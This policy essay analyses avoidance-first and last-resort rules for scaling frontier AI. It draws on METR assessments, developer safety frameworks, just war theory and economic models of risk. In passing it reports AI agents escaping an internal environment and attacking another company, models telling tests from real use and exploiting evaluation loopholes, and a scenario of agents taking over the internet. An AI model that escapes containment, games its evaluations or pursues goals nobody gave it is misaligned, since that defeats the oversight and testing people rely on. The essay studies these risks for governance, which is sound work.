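# Avoidance-first and last-resort rules for scaling AI capabilities

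## How developers decide to scale, and where a rule could intervene

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, keep building more capable AI models, including those behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their models are at or near the highest capability available when they are trained. Each new model results from a series of choices about everything from computing power to release, and any of these choices to create or use a more capable model is a scaling decision. At present, developers are mostly free to make these decisions. An avoidance-first rule would make not scaling the default, and a developer that wanted to scale would have to show that safer options were inadequate. A last-resort condition is the strict form of that test, since it allows an act only if no less dangerous alternative would serve its purpose. Both phrases describe a family of rules, and neither is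 an established name in AI policy.

The possible harms are large and partly hypothetical. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Cyberattacks are less hypothetical, since criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. By September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents pursuing goals nobody gave them could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (*We Must Pace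 the Frontier*, 2026). He does not explain how he arrived at that timeframe, and he wrote after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### What scaling consists of

A developer can raise a model's capabilities in several ways and usually works on all of them at once. It can use more compute (specialised chips and the calculations they perform) and more data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since January 2025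 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, rather than from size alone.

The newest source of gains is research done by AI. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, divide this work into software engineering, which is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is choosing which experiments are worth trying. Progress in either can yield methods that get more capability from the same chips and data. If AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

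METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up. METR's best guess was that the use of AI in research explained much of it. If METR is right, a law that held the growth of training compute to its past rate would not have prevented any of the speed-up.

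### The decision points, in order

A rule can apply at any of six points. The early points come before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The developer can test the model at the later points, but by then some things have happened that can't be undone.

The first decision is to commit compute. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. At this stage only the money is unrecoverable, because no dangerous model exists yet and the chips could still serve existing customers or train smaller models. But a company that has paid for a large cluster has a strong reason to use it for a large model, so it is less free in its next decision than it appears. A rule at this stage would not restrict what developers do with hardware they already own, including training existing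 models further and searching for better algorithms. It would also restrict a good deal of harmless computing.

Pretraining then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The run creates a file of weights that can be stolen, and anyone who copies it can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The developer can delete its own copy but not a thief's. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so a developer that had to justify a run before starting it could only forecast what the model would be able to do. A rule that covered only new pretraining runs would still let developers improve existing models through reinforcement learning, longer computing time and better tools, which have produced much of the recent progress.

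During further training, developers alternate rounds of training with rounds of tests until the model does what they want. This is a natural point to pause, because there is now a model to examine. But the tests have become less reliable. Models distinguish tests from real use more often, and they find loopholes in the evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Testing can also cause harm. The OpenAI agents of July were unreleased models that broke out of a closed internal environment. Each round of training also produces new weights to protect and teaches the staff a method they will remember. A rule that exempted small training runs would miss some cheap methods, such as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples. A rule on further training would not restrict the use of existing models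 as they are, or the software that turns them into agents.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Fist and Khan put the usual gap between internal use and public release at weeks to months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's assessment that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Staff with access to the most capable one reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, though these self-reports came partly from informal polls on the company's chat system. A company can quickly switch such a model off, but it would be harder to undo what the model did with its access, such as code that is now part of the company's systems, and the company would first have to find the changes. Outsiders know little about this stage. A rule that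 took effect at internal deployment would cover it without restricting training or isolated testing, whereas a rule that took effect only at release would not cover it at all.

Using the model in AI research often involves the same model and the same staff, but the product is the next model. If the developer later withdraws the model, it will still have any better training method the model helped to find, and any successor already trained with that method. A rule at this point would be narrow in one respect, since the developer could still sell the model and customers could still use it for medicine or accounting. But it is hard to define what counts as AI research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code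 for the systems that serve finished models to users. Drafters would have to decide whether an agent that watches a training run overnight is doing AI research, and they could easily decide badly. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, so a ban on fully autonomous research would leave most of today's speed-up in place.

The last point where a rule could intervene is release, when a developer either hosts the model and sells access or publishes the weights. A developer that hosts the model can add filters, ban users or withdraw the product, although it cannot undo what users have already done or recall the outputs they have saved. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this and cannot recall them, and people who download them can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored. A rule on release therefore helps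 most against misuse by the public. It does little about stolen weights or a model that escapes control inside the company, because it does not restrict what the developer does before release.

### The pace in late 2026

The faster models improve, the less time a rule has to work with. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's work on time horizons, which measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the time horizon at about a working week, doubling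 roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The gains are also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI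 and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

These findings can all be true, because models are improving quickly on work with a checkable answer but lag on work that needs judgement. How much of AI research needs judgement is unsettled. Reviewers still have little time. METR's eleven weeks ran from mid-August to late October, and Anthropic finished training two more models over roughly the same period.

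### Why developers go ahead despite their doubts

Amodei describes his doubts about building AI and his reasons for doing it anyway. He argues that not building it either deprives people of its benefits, which he says include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also hopes that a careful company's commercial success will push its rivals to compete on safety.

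The argument depends on what would happen if the company abstained. If rivals would build much the same model a few months later, abstaining delays the model by those few months, and the company loses income and influence. If rivals are far behind, or would hold back too, the delay is much longer, which is why the size of the leads between developers matters so much. But every developer can reason this way about the others, so all of them may scale faster than any of them would choose if they could decide together. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies have signed an open letter calling on the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei himself now wants companies, and later governments, to coordinate on "pacing", meaning taking adequate time to make models safe without halting training.

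Developers also have simpler reasons to scale. Bengio and colleagues observe that rapid development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was examining it. Researchers also value the tools a rule might take away. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a limit on using models in AI research would meet more resistance inside a company than a delayed product launch.

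### Safety frameworks and the main kinds of rule

Developers have written most existing rules on scaling for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks in force that year at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were similar. Each company tested its models for abilities in biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and studied worrying results more closely. If the danger looked real, the company was to add safeguards before deploying the model, and in some cases to delay deployment or stop training. Google DeepMind's framework also called for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

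A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this practice into law, but most of it remains voluntary, and the developer usually writes the policy, runs the tests and interprets the results. An outside reader may interpret them differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that view on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

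Rules on scaling, in these frameworks and in proposals for laws and treaties, mostly take one of four forms. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which specified safeguards, or a halt, become compulsory. A conditional commitment is a developer's promise to act or hold back only if a stated condition is met, such as rivals doing the same. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A waiting period allows training to go ahead but then bars the developer, for a fixed time, from using the new model to improve later ones.

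## What avoidance-first and last-resort rules require

An avoidance-first rule, stated in full, forbids a developer to scale unless it shows that:

- (a) existing or less capable models cannot achieve its aim;
- (b) it has tried the less dangerous routes to that aim, or they would be futile; and
- (c) the risk that remains is acceptable.

The burden of proof is on the developer throughout, so if the evidence is inconclusive, it does not scale.

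Whether a developer satisfies (a) depends largely on how it is allowed to describe its aim. A company whose aim is "to have the most capable model on the market" satisfies (a) automatically, because no existing model will do. If the aim is to find drug candidates for tuberculosis, a reviewer can check whether an existing model would be enough. Aims are harder to specify for general-purpose models, since a developer builds one model for thousands of uses and discovers many of them afterwards. Drafters could require the developer to name the uses that justify the model and restrict it to those, but that would give up much of what makes a general model valuable.

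Aguirre argues in *How to not build AGI* that the gravest risks come from systems that combine very high capability with high autonomy and generality. A developer can often take a less dangerous route by doing without one of the three. It could train a narrow model for one branch of biology, or a capable general model that answers questions but cannot act on its own. It could also give an existing model better tools or more computing time, though an old model with good enough tools may be as dangerous as a new one. Reviewers would therefore have to compare the dangers of whole systems, regardless of how old the models are.

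"Acceptable" is vague, and probably has to be at first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes high-level principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, from specific rules, such as a duty to run a particular test. Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers comply. It assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. If that is right, it makes sense for the developer to argue its case and for someone else to decide.

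### Where the ordering comes from

Impact assessment normally puts avoidance first, in an order practitioners call the mitigation hierarchy: avoid, reduce, restore, compensate. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, adapts this hierarchy for AI. Avoiding a harm means changing the system, or how people build and use it, at the outset so that the harm does not arise. Reducing a harm means making it smaller. Restoring means returning the people affected to a situation at least as good as before, and compensation is for cases where nothing else is possible or effective. The framework prescribes this order and calls for keeping decisions about avoiding and reducing harm separate from decisions about compensating for it.

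Their scale ranks harms by how far people can recover from them, which shows why the order matters. Harms such as death and long-term illness are at the bottom because they may be irreversible. Restoration is useless for these harms and compensation is a poor substitute, so only the first two steps offer much protection.

Product safety follows a similar order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the three steps of ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. The assumption is that protection built into a product, such as designing a toy without small parts, will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

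The later layers of protection are especially weak for AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that users can fairly easily recover harmful abilities that a developer has tried to make a model "unlearn". One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Filtering the training data so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge is the closest equivalent to inherently safe design. This may work for complex scientific subjects, but it has worked less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. So there is a reasonable case for not creating a dangerous ability in the first place.

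But neither hierarchy contains a duty not to build. For Leslie and colleagues, avoiding a harm usually means building the system differently, and Guide 51 presupposes a product that somebody intends to make. An avoidance-first rule applies the same ordering one step earlier, to whether the project should go ahead at all. The reasoning largely holds there, since a model that nobody trains needs no guards, but the rule lacks the authority of established practice, so its advocates should not claim that product safety already requires it.

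### Two readings of "last resort"

The fullest analysis of last resort comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is permissible. *The Condition of Last Resort* notes that the requirement is widely accepted, but whether it is defensible depends on its interpretation and moral rationale.

Read literally, a last-resort rule requires a state to try every alternative before it fights. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, relays the philosopher Michael Walzer's classic objection that nobody can ever know they have reached the last option, because there is always something else to do. The objection applies equally to AI, because a developer can always try another prompt, another tool or another month of experiments with the old model. A literal last-resort rule would therefore be a permanent ban, and drafters who want a ban should write one openly. The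 literal reading can also be too weak, because brief attempts could satisfy it. Aloyo considers a state that runs through diplomacy and sanctions within a few hours, and a developer could similarly try an old model for an afternoon and declare that it had failed.

On the comparative reading, scaling is a last resort if no available alternative is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, war is not a last resort on this reading if diplomacy is less harmful and at least as likely to avert the threat. If diplomacy is less harmful but also less likely to work, whether war is a last resort depends on whether the reduction in expected harm is large enough that the state must accept the lower chance of success.

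Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, gives this a structure. Proportionality considers an act on its own: are its benefits large enough to justify its harms? Last resort compares the result with the same calculation for each alternative. Hurka also gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to its benefits. In symbols, let V be the value of achieving the aim, p the chance that an option achieves it, h the option's expected harm, and w the extra weight on harm. Scaling (s) passes only if, for every alternative (a),

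(p_s − p_a) × V > w × (h_s − h_a).

An act can be worth its harms and still be wrong because a less harmful option would do nearly as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aim is worth 100. A new model has an 80% chance of achieving it, with an expected harm of 10. An existing model has a 60% chance, with an expected harm of 1. The new model adds 20 in expected benefit and 9 in expected harm, so it passes a comparison with the existing model if harms and benefits count equally. If harms count three times as much, the extra harm counts as 27 and the new model fails. It would still pass a proportionality test that considered it alone, because its expected benefit of 80 exceeds its weighted harm of 30.

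For Hurka, only other ways of achieving the same aim count as alternatives. The United States might have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa, but the war could still have been a last resort. He also excludes some benefits from the calculation. A war is no more justified because it happens to end a recession, although economic benefits may count if they come from achieving the war's just cause. By analogy, a developer could not justify building a stronger model by citing the revenue or prestige it would gain. It could perhaps cite the economic value of a cure the model found, if the cure was the aim.

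### Whether the comparison adds anything

Aloyo thinks just war theory should drop last resort. Three of the four versions he distinguishes can require a peaceful option that harms more innocent people than war would, such as sanctions that would kill twice as many people as a war with the same chance of success. The fourth, which he finds most plausible, avoids this by comparing harms directly, but he argues that it then repeats what a good account of proportionality already requires.

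His argument exposes a flaw in condition (a). If an existing model could achieve the aim but was easy for criminals to manipulate, the condition would block a new model that was more capable and safer. Drafters should add that the existing model must achieve the aim without posing more danger than the new one, because declining to scale is usually, but not necessarily, the safer course.

Aloyo is right that the comparative reading is a way of weighing harms and benefits. Hurka, whose work he relies on, also calls last resort a comparative version of proportionality. Part of the dispute is about labels, since somebody has to make the comparison whatever it is called. The rule still differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it restricts which benefits count and, above all, because of its burden of proof. John Lango, one of the philosophers Aloyo discusses, would require "clear and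 convincing evidence" that the alternatives would fail or do substantially worse. If estimates of a new model's expected harm ranged from 5 to 40, a cost-benefit analyst might use a figure in the middle. A developer under an avoidance-first rule would have to show that scaling was justified even at 40, or that 40 was not credible.

The test is tilted against scaling to protect against developers' own optimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses preventive wars, which a state fights before its enemy has any realistic plan of attack. Such a war could in principle be a last resort, but people almost always overestimate what military force will achieve and overlook its unintended consequences, so international law must stay strict. In reply to a similar worry, Aloyo argues that careful estimates of success and harm already include the uncertainty. That is true if the person making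 them is unbiased, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions on a model is not well placed to be impartial. To protect against this bias, the rules will sometimes forbid scaling that would have been worthwhile.

The time an alternative takes also matters. Aloyo imagines negotiations during the Rwandan genocide that have a reasonable chance of success but take two weeks, while the killing continues. Several of the philosophers he discusses hold that a state need only try alternatives with a reasonable chance of success, and only for a reasonable time. That is the most workable reading of condition (b). The developer would try each promising alternative for a fixed period and would only have to show that the rest were futile. How to value the delay itself is a separate question.

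### How existing frameworks reverse the order

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

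So scaling is the default, and stopping is the last resort if safeguards fail. The preamble goes further and commits the companies to developing and deploying frontier models to help with the world's greatest challenges. The companies' own safety frameworks also treat stopping as a fallback. The halts listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* apply if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place.

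The Seoul commitments contain a version of condition (c), and the words "only if" mean that a company must establish something before it continues. But no company has to explain what a new model is for, or why an older one would not do. One defence is that many new models may pose no severe risk, so demanding a justification for each would be wasteful. But this defence depends on companies noticing when a model is dangerous, and Ziosi and colleagues find that safety frameworks often leave no margin for errors in the tests. If a company following the Seoul commitments misses a dangerous capability, it goes ahead. An avoidance-first rule would already have stopped the projects that nobody needed, though it would not improve the tests.

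### Precaution, reasonable reduction and licensing

Writers often conflate avoidance-first rules with the precautionary principle, which in its usual form permits or requires protective measures before anyone has proved that a harm will occur. Aguirre invokes the principle to argue that developers should not build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is unsafe. The principle concerns uncertainty about harm, whereas an avoidance-first rule applies even if everyone knows exactly how dangerous a model is, because an existing model might still serve the purpose with less risk. Precaution alone might also rule out a model that was the only way to achieve an important aim, but an avoidance-first rule would permit it if the remaining risk was acceptable.

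Safety engineers often work to a different standard, which is to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Ziosi and colleagues explain that this standard sorts risks into three groups: those nobody can justify, those an operator should reduce where reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept. Engineers normally apply it to an activity that someone has already chosen. A developer could therefore meet the standard by adding every practicable safeguard to a new model, without having asked whether it needed the model. A demanding regulator could count "use the old model" as a practicable way to reduce the risk, which would make the two standards nearly the same.

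A licence can enforce almost any rule. Aguirre proposes licences in tiers, from simple notification for the least capable systems to quantitative guarantees of safety before development for the most capable. Developers would have to make the safety case, so they would bear the burden of proof, as they would under an avoidance-first rule. But a developer could get a licence for a safe model that nobody needed. His proposals on legal liability come closer to avoidance because they give developers a reason to choose less dangerous designs. Developers would face less severe liability if they showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive. He also wants hard limits on computing power, beginning at 10^27 operations for the total that goes into any model's output. These are stricter than a last-resort rule, which would let a developer exceed the limit if it could prove its case.

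### Four test cases

Suppose a company wants a stronger model to find drug candidates for a particular disease. Under the rule, it would first have to give existing models a serious trial on that disease, with good tools and expert help, and consider training a narrow model for the purpose. If the slow step were clinical trials, a stronger model would not help much and the application would fail. A regulator could not refuse merely because the same money would save more lives if spent on clinics, since clinics are not another way of finding the drug. The company could not count what it would earn from the model's other uses. The case is harder if existing models make some progress, but slowly, and patients die in the meantime. The decision would then depend on comparing the chances and harms, and a good trial would at least supply real numbers for that comparison. Amodei's hope of curing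 most major diseases is much too broad to test this way. He would have to break it down into diseases and steps, and existing models might be good enough for many of them.

A company that wants a stronger model for cyber defence has a better claim, because how much ability defenders need depends on what attackers have. If attackers' tools already find flaws that existing models miss, the need is real. The company would still have to consider giving its best existing model to more defenders and having it search for longer. The remaining risk is serious because a model that finds software flaws can usually help to exploit them, and the company also has to guard against theft and escape. But it could limit the model to a small group of defenders. The rule applies separately to each scaling decision, so a good case for restricted use would not justify public release.

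The company might only predict that attackers will have such tools next year. Hurka notes that most versions of just war theory forbid a state to attack another merely because the other has weapons it is likely to use aggressively some day. The parallel is imperfect, because repairing software does not injure anyone and defenders need time to do it. A sensible reviewer might accept a forecast backed by good evidence, but not a general expectation that attackers will improve.

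Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is the most difficult case. A developer might want a stronger model to help solve the problems that stronger models create. If those problems arise only from the developer's own plans, it can avoid them by changing the plans, so condition (a) fails. The developer also may not argue that it would otherwise build something even more dangerous. Hurka concludes that a state cannot support a proposed war by saying it would otherwise fight a worse, unjust one, because he compares war only with morally permitted alternatives.

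The claim is stronger if other companies' models create the need. Models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, which is some evidence that current models fall short. But a stronger model might fail at such work too, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that even experts struggle to check a model's work on very difficult tasks. If the researchers cannot tell good alignment work from bad work that looks plausible, they cannot show that the stronger model would achieve the aim. The best candidates for an exception are therefore tasks that existing models have failed and whose answers people can check, with the stronger model confined to those tasks.

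The last case is a company that wants to release a model because a rival is about to release one. Keeping its market share does not count as a valid aim, for the same reason that economic growth cannot justify a war. If the company argues instead that customers need what the new model can do, the rival's release weakens its case, since customers, and perhaps the company itself, could get the same thing from the rival. That would not be true if the rival refused to sell to them. The company would also have a stronger case if the rival's model was much less safe and its own would draw users away from it. In that second case, the company would have to show that users would switch, because otherwise two dangerous models would be in use.

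The rival's release might, however, make condition (c) easier to satisfy. Hurka measures a war's harm against what would have happened without it. If criminals can already use the rival's model, a second one of similar ability may add little danger. The company could know this only after the release, since rivals postpone launches and models can be weaker than expected. Even then, a small additional risk would satisfy only condition (c), and the company would still need an aim that the rival's model could not serve.

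## When waiting is worth its cost

A developer that holds back today can usually scale later, but it cannot always undo the results of having scaled. The argument for deferral starts from that asymmetry and has four premises:

- some of the harms that scaling may cause are irreversible;
- waiting yields information about the danger, or better safeguards against it;
- the delay costs less than the information and safeguards are worth; and
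- nobody else scales in the meantime.

### Keeping the option open

Economists first worked out the argument for waiting by studying wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered irreversible projects whose future value is uncertain. Suppose a government could clear a forest for farmland. If it compares only the expected values of forest and farmland, it will clear the forest too readily, because it could still clear the forest next year but could not restore the same forest afterward. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value".

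Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for two periods. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown at first but known by the start of the second period. B(1, θ) is the second-period benefit with the project, B(0, θ) the benefit without it, and E means expected value. Then

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

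The first term is what someone can expect if they learn θ before choosing. The second is what they can expect if they have to choose based on the averages. The difference is never negative, since someone who learns θ can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

A positive option value justifies waiting only if it exceeds what the project would have earned in the first period. Option value is zero if nothing anyone could learn would change the decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* reviews the few attempts to measure it. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary valuations right. By contrast, people in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa placed a very high value on having a year to learn more before committing.

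An obvious weakness of the first premise is that waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change. A government that postpones controls keeps its money uncommitted, but the warming continues, and some of it may be permanent. The equivalent for AI is people dying before a cure arrives. Much of what scaling does can also be reversed, since a developer can withdraw a product. Defenders of the premise can reply that the worst outcomes, such as an engineered virus or an AI system beyond anyone's control, are permanent and would do much more harm than a short delay. But this reply rests only on the size of the harms, so someone who thinks the worst outcomes very improbable has no reason to accept it.

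### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a new AI model is safe with probability 0.9, in which case scaling is worth +100, and unsafe with probability 0.1, in which case scaling is worth −500. Scaling now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so a developer that had to decide today should scale. Now suppose the developer can wait and learn whether the model is safe, but waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth. It then scales only if the model is safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81. Waiting is about twice as good as scaling now, even though the model is probably safe.

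Without any learning, the delayed gamble would be worth 0.9 × 90 − 50 = 31, so the delay alone lowers its value by 9. Learning the truth raises the value from 31 to 81, so the option value is 50, which equals the expected loss the developer avoids.

Real tests miss some dangers. If waiting detects danger with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the option value falls to 50d. With no rival, waiting is better when 50d is more than 9, or d is above 0.18. Even a fairly bad test is enough because the loss from disaster is so much larger than the loss from delay. But false alarms can remove most of the advantage of waiting. If the test caught every unsafe model but also led the developer to abandon half of the safe ones, waiting would be worth 40.5, barely more than scaling now.

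Suppose the test is perfect, but a rival scales first with probability q, at a value of −20 to everyone. Waiting is then worth 81(1 − q) − 20q, which is above 40 only if q is below about 0.41. A weaker test lowers this limit. If waiting detects danger half the time, q must be below about 0.21.

The −20 contains an assumption about the rival. It is what the original gamble would be worth if the rival's model were unsafe with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. If the rival were exactly as careful as the developer, its scaling would be worth 40 to everyone, and waiting would be the better choice for the world however likely the rival was to go first. So a developer that cites its rivals as a reason not to wait is also claiming to be safer than they are, and each of them may believe this about itself. (The developer would still lose income, but the example counts only the value to everyone.)

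The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever rivals do. He would use very different numbers in the example. If the developer's own model also had a 0.2 probability of being unsafe, scaling now would be worth −20, no better than letting the rival go first, and waiting would be better unless the rival was certain to scale. Much of the dispute about whether one company should stop alone is about whether the expected benefits of its next model outweigh the risks.

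### Slow adoption and what people learn from it

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) puts the same reasoning into an economic model. Each sector of the economy chooses when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster that harms every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. One of the paper's examples is schools, which may be unable to remove language models once pupils rely on them, even if the models turn out to harm learning.

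In the main version, where a disaster does more damage than the technology is worth, a sector should adopt only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is society's discount rate. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is what the sector would lose in that case, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the damage (δ times output) exceeds the new technology's output.

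As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear, and that half the sectors cannot switch back. Under their updating rule, 20 years without a disaster would reduce μ to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

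In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its possible damage grows with its capability, while a short delay sacrifices little if most of the benefits are far in the future. The result reverses in sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and they call the values of the main parameters hugely uncertain.

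The model supports a limit on scaling less than it may appear to. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so society can wait and adopt a better version later. This resembles a situation in which developers keep building AI models but release them slowly. If developers stopped building them, neither the benefits nor the potential damage would grow during the wait.

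In the model, society also becomes better informed at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can notice misuse before a technology is widespread, but they concede that early use may teach people how to use it safely, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. The problem is worse for an AI model that nobody has trained, because a year without a disaster provides no evidence about that model. This is the main objection to the second premise.

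Part of the reply is that some safeguards do not require the new model. Fist and Khan point out that defenders may be unable to develop and distribute protection against engineered viruses, such as good protective equipment, before an AI-enabled attack, and that faster AI progress leaves them even less time. A delay helps if someone uses the time to make such equipment. Fist and Khan want the US government to take low-regret steps now so that it could support a slowdown later, but they do not call for an immediate one.

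### How much risk the benefits justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The model implies that society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer.

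In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the annual risk of extinction is 1% and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, as it does in many standard economic models, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start the AI in either case. Jones says he made up the annual risk figures.

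Jones then considers a single, immediate risk of extinction. If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%, because he says longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". The third premise therefore depends heavily on what the benefits are. Medicine is a much stronger reason to hurry than greater wealth, which is a weak reason for people who are already rich. Jones notes that poorer people could reasonably accept more risk for greater wealth.

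Jones acknowledges that his calculations leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. A correction in August 2025 reported that an error had kept the code from finding the best pauses, and that for some values pausing was better than not pausing.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes the most forceful case for quickly launching superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives a life expectancy of about (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years people would have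 if it were never launched, as long as the risk is below about 97%.

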